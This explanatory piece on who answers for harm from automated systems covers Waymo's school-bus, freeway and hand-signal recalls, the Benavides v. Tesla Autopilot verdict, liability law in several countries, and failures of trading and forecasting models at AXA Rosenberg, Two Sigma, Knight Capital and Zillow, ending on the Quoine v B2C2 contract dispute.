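That seems to have happened on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

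The taxi sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service whose staff advise driverless cars from a distance. While the taxi waited, another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind the taxi followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

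The agent gave the wrong answer, but other people had decided when the taxi should ask, how to word the question and what to do with the reply. The NTSB is still working on the probable cause and has not yet published who wrote the question or what the agent could see.

The wording is ambiguous, because "no" can mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, or that it is one but its signals are off. An agent who saw a single image taken between two flashes might have thought the lights were off. The question also asked agents to describe the scene, but the taxi used the answer in deciding to go. Agents might take more care in answering "Is it safe and legal to pass this vehicle?", particularly if they knew that children might be crossing.

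How far a taxi should rely on an answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the taxi loses 30 points for waiting another 30 seconds and 10,000 for driving past a bus that is loading children. It should then go only if the chance that the bus is loading is below 0.3%. If the taxi's initial estimate is 50% and the agent is right 99% of the time, the chance is still 1% after a "No", so the taxi should wait. A second "No" from another agent would reduce it to about 0.01% if the two agents' errors were independent, but two people looking at the same poor image could easily make the same mistake.

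Waymo's designers could instead have made the taxi wait for as long as its sensors detected a stop arm, whatever the agent answered. That would sometimes leave a taxi stuck behind a sign that only looked like a stop arm, which is the kind of problem remote assistance exists to solve. Waymo therefore has to choose which software decisions an agent may overrule.

More taxis may come to depend on remote staff. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies had until 1 July to meet new state rules that increase human involvement, with people in a central support system rather than in the car. Remote agents see only what the company's cameras and screens show them, whereas the person Uber relied on in Tempe had the whole road in front of her.

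### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following spring, several of its taxis drove into construction zones. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two causes: a taxi might wrongly prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards, or it might not recognise the construction zone.

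The first cause resembles the school-bus fault, because a sensible aim took priority over a more important one. Moving over to avoid a slow lorry, for example, is usually good driving, but not if the next lane is closed and people are working in it. Engineers can correct this by changing the priorities. To correct the second cause, they have to improve detection, which is harder because every construction site has a different layout.

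By September, Waymo was expanding its freeway service to Austin. Its taxis had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. In another incident that month, a Waymo taxi briefly used the shoulder of Interstate 280 as it tried to overtake police who were driving in front of traffic to slow it down.

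On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department pointed out that the latest incidents happened despite corrective measures after those in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that new measures work. After the first recall, this behaviour was foreseeable, although Waymo may have believed that it had solved the problem.

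Waymo then took its taxis off freeways nationwide, and on 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The interim remedy is to keep the taxis off freeways while Waymo develops a permanent one. This restricts their operational design domain without changing how they drive. It is the most reliable of Waymo's fixes, since a taxi that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, but it also takes away a service that passengers want.

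Limits on where a car may drive work less well for floods than for fixed features such as freeways, because a street that was dry when the trip began may flood. On faster roads, Waymo's taxis could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable, slow down and still drive into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as a temporary remedy, but in May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because taxis were entering flooded streets.

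### An officer hidden from view

On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026. A taxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the taxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the officer was temporarily out of the taxi's view.

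This was probably the crash in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a federal report about a Waymo taxi in Austin that month. That taxi was travelling at 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury.

Waymo's taxi behaved as if an officer's signal had ended when it could no longer detect him, whereas a human driver knows that the signal still applies while a passing lorry hides the officer. Uber's software had also failed to keep using helpful information eight years earlier, when it discarded the woman's past movements each time it reclassified her.

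A taxi that remembered every signal indefinitely would block the intersection if an officer stopped it and then left. Engineers have to choose how long a signal should last and what evidence should cancel it. For instance, the taxi could wait until it detects the officer again, and ask remote assistance for help if he does not reappear within a minute.

Waymo probably did not foresee the fault before the crash in May. For at least the next four months, it knew of the crash and kept its taxis running while it discussed with NHTSA how the taxis should respond to hand signals. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, but it is too early to know whether the update works.

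### Waymo's record against human drivers

These cases come from a very large amount of driving. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and the company now provides more than half a million trips a week. It says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In December 2025, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had injury crashes involving pedestrians at a twelfth of the human rate.

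Both figures come from Waymo, which compares its cars with human drivers it considers statistically comparable. The result therefore depends on which drivers, roads and types of crash the company includes. A fair comparison would use the same streets, because a taxi that avoids freeways and bad weather faces different risks from the average driver.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars. For example, a fleet that drove four times as far with a crash rate a quarter lower would have three times as many crashes. The analysis is independent evidence that the taxis are improving, but it compares Waymo with its own past, not with human drivers.

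In January 2026, Peña wrote that Waymo's taxis safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026). If that means 2,000 a week, the taxis had about 40,000 encounters in the first 20 weeks of the school year. Austin had counted 24 violations by then and Atlanta's schools recorded six, or fewer than one per 1,000 encounters in total. The true rate is probably higher, because other districts may not have recorded their violations. Waymo's Safety Board considered the rate for human drivers before the recall, but the company left that figure out of its filing. Drivers in Austin also commit these violations, and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January.

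Crash statistics miss nearly all of these events because they don't count a taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. They also don't show that a software fault can affect many vehicles at once. Waymo's August release put the same fault in 3,067 vehicles, while a driver who misunderstands the law on school buses endangers only the children on her own route. A good fix can reach all of those vehicles within two weeks, much faster than anyone could retrain 3,067 drivers.

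In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo argued that its car had greatly reduced the speed and severity of the impact. NHTSA is investigating the car's "intended behavior in school zones", including whether it keeps to posted speed limits when children are arriving or leaving. Fast braking helps once a child runs into the road, but Waymo's engineers also decide how fast the taxi approaches a school.

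## Who is liable when a self-driving car causes harm?

The NTSB traced the Tempe crash to choices by an operator, engineers and managers, but it cannot make any of them pay damages. Courts can, although they consider narrower questions than crash investigators do. Liability depends on what an injured person can prove and on whether local law holds the driver, the owner, the insurer or the software developer responsible first.

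### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a car has learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs, and it hits a cyclist. She can sue for negligence if somebody owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her injury. This is easy to show against a supervising driver who was reading his messages. Against the carmaker, she has to show what a careful company would have done differently, such as removing rolling stops from the training clips. Evidence that engineers knew about the behavior and didn't fix it would greatly strengthen her case.

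She can also sue the maker under strict product liability. She has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from its intended design, as when a car has a cracked brake pipe. A design defect affects every item. A warning defect is the maker's failure to properly tell users about a danger.

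Learned behaviour does not fit this scheme neatly, because no engineer designed the rolling stop. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects. Judge Beth Bloom rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided which claims could go to trial. She explained that a manufacturing defect arises when something goes wrong in making one particular product, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that this car differed from what Tesla intended. By the same reasoning, behaviour that every copy of a network has learned would probably be a design defect.

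Florida courts have two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The cyclist may have a stronger case if she criticises the choices that people made around the neural network, such as where the car lets drivers turn the system on and how it checks that they are watching the road, because she cannot point to a line of code in the network that Tesla should have changed.

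In a criminal case, prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For a serious offence, they usually have to show that the accused was reckless or far less careful than a reasonable person would have been.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, a simpler driver-assistance system than FSD, to steer within the lane and control the speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the pedal.

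About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash. McGee admitted that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

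Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They also sued McGee, who settled with them separately, according to an earlier report in Fortune (2025).

### The case against Tesla's design and marketing

The plaintiffs did not need to explain how Autopilot's software worked inside. They mainly attacked three choices about its use.

- *Where it worked*: The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Tesla nevertheless let drivers turn it on on roads like Card Sound Road.
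- *How it kept drivers attentive*: In three months, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He could get it back by pulling over, shifting into Park and then into Drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not seriously restrict his use of the system.
- *What it did about obstacles*: An expert for the plaintiffs, Alan Moore, said that if the car had braked or sounded a warning when it detected the obstacles, McGee or the car could have avoided the crash or made it much less severe.

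Tesla deliberately let drivers use Autopilot outside its intended roads, and the plaintiffs' experts argued that inattention like McGee's was a foreseeable result. Moore suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced shutdowns. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that, according to Digital Trends, could similarly suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. The update shows that such a change was possible, but not that Tesla should have thought of it by 2019.

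The plaintiffs also blamed Tesla's marketing. Tesla had claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. But there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial, and he did not think Elon Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car.

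Bloom dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misled people, because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said. Tesla's marketing still mattered to the claim about warnings. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee of the obvious danger of not watching the road. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might not be obvious to someone who had heard what Tesla said about it.

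She also found that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than warnings, since they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The manual did, but McGee had not read it, which in Florida would normally defeat a claim about the manual's warnings. Bloom let the jury decide because an expert had testified that the manual, available only in electronic form, was hard to use.

### The case against the driver

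Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that because he was speeding, not watching the road and pressing the accelerator, "no other car in existence would have stopped". Tesla's emergency braking could respond to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but Tesla had not designed it to stop for the side of a parked car. Industry guidance at the time also left drivers to decide when to use such systems.

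This is a strong answer to the complaint about braking, but a weaker one to the complaint that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for. According to the plaintiffs, General Motors already prevented drivers from using its Super Cruise system outside its intended roads, and the NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and other makers in 2017. Tesla replied that the plaintiffs' experts could not name any car from 2019 with all the features they wanted. But the lack of one feature is enough for a design defect if it made the car unreasonably dangerous and helped cause the crash.

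Causation was the hardest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. But the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the accident, and an accident can have several such factors. Bloom decided that they had enough evidence of causation to go to a jury.

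### How the jury divided the blame

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called this a major vindication of the plaintiffs' defect theory, although the verdict might be overturned on appeal.

The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million. It awarded Benavides's parents a combined $59 million for their pain and suffering, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla had to pay 33% of the $129 million total, or about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, so Tesla owed about $243 million in all.

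Tesla does not owe McGee's 67% share, which came to $86.4 million, so the plaintiffs can collect only his settlement toward it. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

If McGee, the driver, had sued, he would have collected nothing in most states because he was 67% at fault, according to Marquette University Law School. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise the car, so their claim was much stronger than a Tesla driver's would be.

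### Tesla's appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash.

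Tesla seems more likely to reduce the punitive damages than to escape liability altogether. It argued in its August motion that Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only for a disregard of human life "equivalent to manslaughter". In an earlier case, *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow them on a record that Tesla called materially identical.

Tesla also argued that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the court multiplies only Tesla's share of the compensation, the cap is about $128 million, which would cut the total bill to $170 million. If it multiplies the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the award would not change.

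The attorneys general of all three states in the Eleventh Circuit asked the court to reverse the verdict against Tesla or at least apply the cap to the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That finding does not settle whether punitive damages are justified, because a company responsible for a third of an accident can still have behaved very badly.

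NetChoice, a technology trade group that joined other business groups in supporting Tesla, says the award applies today's standards to a 2019 car and will discourage innovation. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products. Both effects are plausible. A limit on where drivers can use a system costs its maker little, so liability for leaving it out should not deter many companies from offering driver assistance.

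### Cases that no jury decided

*Benavides* was unusual in reaching a verdict, as Tesla has settled many other cases or had them dismissed. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

In 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed Johna Story, a 71-year-old woman who was directing traffic around an accident on an Arizona highway. The earlier crashes at the scene had happened in blinding sun glare. Her daughter sued Tesla and the car's driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). The settlement meant that no court decided whether FSD's performance in glare was a defect. NHTSA is still investigating how well the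 system detects when its cameras have poor visibility.

In another case, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when his Model S hit a fire engine in California in 2023. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. The judge called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a trial, but Tesla settled in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. The judge had found only that the claim was good enough to proceed, and a jury might still have rejected it.

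Settlements get money to families sooner and spare them the risk of losing at trial. But they give engineers at other companies little guidance about which design choices courts will treat as defects.

### Prosecuting the person behind the wheel

Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. A grand jury later charged the car's operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

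A civil jury could have divided responsibility between the operator and Uber by percentage, as in *Benavides*, but a criminal court could not. Prosecutors could use the video of the operator looking down to show that she was at fault. But several groups of people made Uber's decisions about object classes, braking and staffing, and possibly none of those people knew enough to have been reckless.

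Prosecutors have also charged ordinary drivers. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, and killed two people. Its driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed Californian freeway and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on, but the highway patrol said that drivers are still responsible when they use driver assistance, according to Digital Trends.

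Companies have more often faced criminal charges for hiding what happened in a crash than for the crash itself. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine because its report to NHTSA on the San Francisco crash had left out that its car dragged the pedestrian.

### Laws for cars that drive themselves

When nobody in the car is driving, the law needs someone else to answer for it. Countries have chosen different people.

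In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving car to have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its maker or software developer, which answers to the government for how the car drives. A "user in charge", a person in the car who may have to take over, is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. This immunity ends if the car signals that the person must take over and the time for doing so runs out. A car without a user in charge needs a licensed operator to oversee it.

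The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or suffers serious injury. It also bans marketing that is likely to make people think a car can drive itself when it isn't authorised to. The complaint against Tesla in Florida included a similar claim about misleading marketing. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

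An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation in Britain. If an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, its insurer pays the victim. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was negligent or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Act doesn't define exactly when a car that drove faultlessly has "caused" an accident, so courts will have to decide.

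In Germany, liability falls first on the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it and carries its insurance. The keeper is liable for injuries even if nobody was at fault, whether a human or a computer was driving. When automated driving causes the harm, the usual limit on this liability doubles, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. A law in force since July 2021 allows driverless vehicles in approved areas and requires a human technical supervisor, who can shut a vehicle down remotely.

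The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the maker. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. The directive treats software as a product, and a product can be defective because its maker failed to supply a safety update. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

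That last rule could matter a lot for trained software. In *Benavides*, the expert Mary Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently, because it was unclear how the systems depended on each other. This uncertainty weakened one part of the plaintiffs' case in Florida, but under the directive it might have been a reason to presume a defect.

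American liability law comes mostly from the states. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill on self-driving cars that would have preserved injury claims under state law, but the Senate did not pass it. A new version, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, came before a House subcommittee in February 2026.

States also decide who is responsible for traffic violations. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead. The company must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict the company's permit. A notice does not compensate anyone, but it could be useful evidence in a lawsuit.

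### One collision under four sets of rules

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian on a crossing because its software misjudges her path, and her losses are $1 million or £1 million. In one version, a driver is supposed to be supervising the car but is looking at his phone, and the court holds him 67% responsible and the maker 33%, as in *Benavides*. In the other, the car is a driverless taxi designed and operated by one company. For the driverless version in England, suppose also that the 2024 Act is fully in force.

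| Collision | Who pays her | What she has to prove | Who can recover from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, supervised car | No-fault insurance first, up to $10,000; then the driver for his 67% and the maker for its 33% | The driver's negligence and a defect in the car | Nobody, because each pays only its own share |
| Florida, driverless taxi | No-fault insurance first; then the taxi company or its liability insurer | Negligence or a defect | Nobody, if the company is the only one at fault |
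| England, supervised car | The driver's insurer, for the full £1 million | The driver's negligence | The insurer can seek £330,000 from the maker if it proves a defect |
| England, driverless taxi | The taxi's insurer, for the full £1 million | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer can seek the money from the company if it proves the company liable |

A pedestrian hit by a supervised car in Florida is in the weakest position. Florida does not require most drivers to insure against injuring other people. If the driver has no insurance and no savings, the pedestrian cannot make the carmaker pay the driver's share, and she may collect only about a third of her losses. In England, the driver must have insurance, so a pedestrian can leave the argument about the software to the driver's insurer. But she is unlikely to get punitive damages, because English courts very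 rarely award them.

The Florida pedestrian would be in a better position if the car that hit her were a driverless taxi. State law treats the automated driving system as the operator of such a car, so the company cannot blame an inattentive driver. The company must also carry at least $1 million of liability insurance while the taxi is taking passengers. She still has to prove that the company was negligent or that its software was defective, which could require experts and years in court. In England, that task falls to an insurer, which has more money for experts and may see many claims about the same software.

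## Who answers for a faulty trading or forecasting model?

Unlike a pedestrian hit by a car, an investor whose fund loses money often cannot tell whether anything went wrong, because even a good forecasting model loses money in some years. The investor agreed to bear ordinary losses, so to recover anything she usually has to show that somebody broke a duty to her, for instance by hiding a known fault.

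A model may contain an error, or an employee may change it without permission. A firm may install sound software incorrectly, and managers may rely on a forecast more than its accuracy justifies.

### A missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions, using a model that chose investments largely without human involvement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment managers and brokers, found a serious error in the model. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), one part of the model valued companies, another measured risks, and a third, the Optimizer, weighed value against risk and recommended a portfolio.

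In April 2007, the firm introduced a new version of the risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the Optimizer. The code failed to convert some risk figures from decimals to percentages, so the Optimizer received a mix of the two. As a result, it gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as those of a particular industry or country.

Suppose an optimiser scores each portfolio by its expected return minus 0.2 times its industry risk, both in percent. A portfolio spread over many industries has an expected return of 6 and a risk of 5, so it scores 5. One with most of its money in banks has an expected return of 7 and a risk of 15, so it scores 4, and the optimiser picks the first. If the risks are mistakenly supplied as decimals, 0.05 and 0.15, the scores become 5.99 and 6.97, and the optimiser picks the banks. The error has the same effect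 as dividing the weight of 0.2 by 100, even though nobody has changed the weight.

An employee discovered the error in June 2009, more than two years after it began, and wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and to leave the correction until the next version of the risk model. He also told them not to inform the global chief investment officer, and he did not ask for a serious estimate of what the error was costing.

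Clients were already complaining about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries, which the error had partly caused. The firm blamed market volatility. In October, Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model. The chief executive learned of the error in November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him. Clients found out in April 2010, two weeks after SEC examiners arrived at the firm's offices.

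The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. Three AXA Rosenberg companies agreed to repay clients that amount and pay a $25 million penalty, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud*. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a ban from the industry, without admitting or denying the findings.

The repayment covered the whole loss, including the two years when nobody at the firm knew of the error. But the fraud case against Rosenberg concerned what he did after June 2009, when he knew about the error and had accepted it. The SEC's order against him does not name the two programmers.

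Rosenberg could hide the error because only he and a few trusted employees had full access to the code. Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's enforcement director, said that firms like Rosenberg's often keep their models away from compliance and risk staff to protect trade secrets, according to Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg pays $242m over quant coding cock-up and cover-up*.

### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

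Too many people could change the models at Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager with more than $60 billion. The firm kept the code of its live trading models in a protected file that only its engineers could update, but it kept the parameters of some models in a database that staff could alter without approval, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*.

A model's parameters need protection as well as its code, because both determine its forecasts. If a model forecasts a return as 0.5 times one signal plus 0.5 times another, anyone who changes the first 0.5 to zero has made a different model without changing the code.

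Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, according to the SEC (2025), but the firm took more than four years to deal with it. Between 2021 and 2023, one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes that materially affected 14 live models, all of which he or his subordinates had developed. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint* reports that some clients lost about $165 million as a result, while others gained more than $400 million.

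Two Sigma's clients as a group were therefore better off by at least $235 million, but the overall gain did not help those who had lost. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also settled a separate charge over its treatment of whistleblowers. It did not admit or deny wrongdoing. In September 2025, federal prosecutors charged a former Two Sigma researcher with fraud, alleging that he had secretly altered his models to increase his pay.

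The SEC did not treat the employee's conduct as an excuse for Two Sigma. Like Uber with its operators' phones, the firm knew staff could misuse the system and was slow to stop them. Its clients could not protect themselves because they could not see who had access to the database.

### Old code on one server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order-routing software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market, but made no forecasts. On 1 August 2012, the software made trades that neither Knight nor its customers wanted, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

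The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years, to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. That code counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

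In July 2012, Knight's staff installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. To activate it, they reused a yes-or-no setting in each order, called a flag, that had previously activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked.

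Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others that it had sold short. Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in the shares of 37 companies while their prices moved by over 10%. This gave some other investors worse prices and others better ones.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, a system had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because Power Peg then started on those servers too.

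The unwanted shares went into an account with a limit of $2 million. At the average rate that morning, Knight passed this limit in less than a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved the company from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a rival, Getco. The $12 million settlement was less than 3% of what Knight had lost. The SEC did not have to show intent to harm, because the rule Knight broke requires brokers to have adequate controls. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

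### Buying houses on a forecast

Zillow, an American property website, used forecasts of house prices to buy homes. Its Zillow Offers business bought houses for cash, did some repairs and tried to resell them a few months later. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, its chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices.

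This was only part of the explanation. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow, trying to buy more houses, had offered more than the values its software and analysts had suggested. If so, managers had decided to accept a thinner margin for error.

An invented example shows how to separate the effects of a forecast error and a manager's decision. Zillow's model forecasts that a house will sell for $400,000. Repairs and other costs are $28,000 and Zillow wants a profit of $8,000, so it should offer $364,000. A manager adds $12,000 to win more sellers, and the house then sells for only $384,000. Zillow loses $20,000 instead of making $8,000, which is $28,000 worse than planned. The forecast error accounts for $16,000 of that shortfall and the manager's decision for $12,000. Zillow has not published the figures outsiders would need to calculate this for its real purchases.

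When the whole housing market slows, nearly all of Zillow's price forecasts are too high at once, so buying more houses multiplies the loss. If the errors on different houses were unrelated, they would mostly cancel out over thousands of purchases. How many houses to buy was a business decision, and it mattered more as the forecasts became less reliable.

Sellers also choose which offers to take. Suppose the model values half of all houses 5% too high and half 5% too low, so its average error is zero. Owners with a good idea of what their house is worth will accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so Zillow overpays by 5% on average for the houses it buys. A test of the model on all houses would not show this overpayment.

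Zillow's shareholders lost money and many of its employees lost their jobs, while people who had sold homes to Zillow at high prices kept the proceeds. A poor forecast alone does not give shareholders a legal claim. Those who sued Zillow argued that it had misled them about how well the business and its pricing were working.

### When two programs make a contract

Courts also have to decide what happens when software makes a deal that no person would have made. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal heard a dispute between Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, which traded on it with its own software.

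B2C2's software based its prices on the orders other people had placed. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of it, knew it would fail if there were too few orders. He therefore set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, a cryptocurrency, that the software sold. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, so the program stopped placing new orders for ether. Over the next six days, the existing orders ran out, and B2C2's software switched to the fallback price. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The customers paid B2C2 about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally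 have cost about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under the exchange's terms, a completed order was irreversible. A risk statement on Quoine's website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice to make the statement part of the contract.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A court can set a contract aside if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In some cases, a court can also do this if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew about these trades when they happened.

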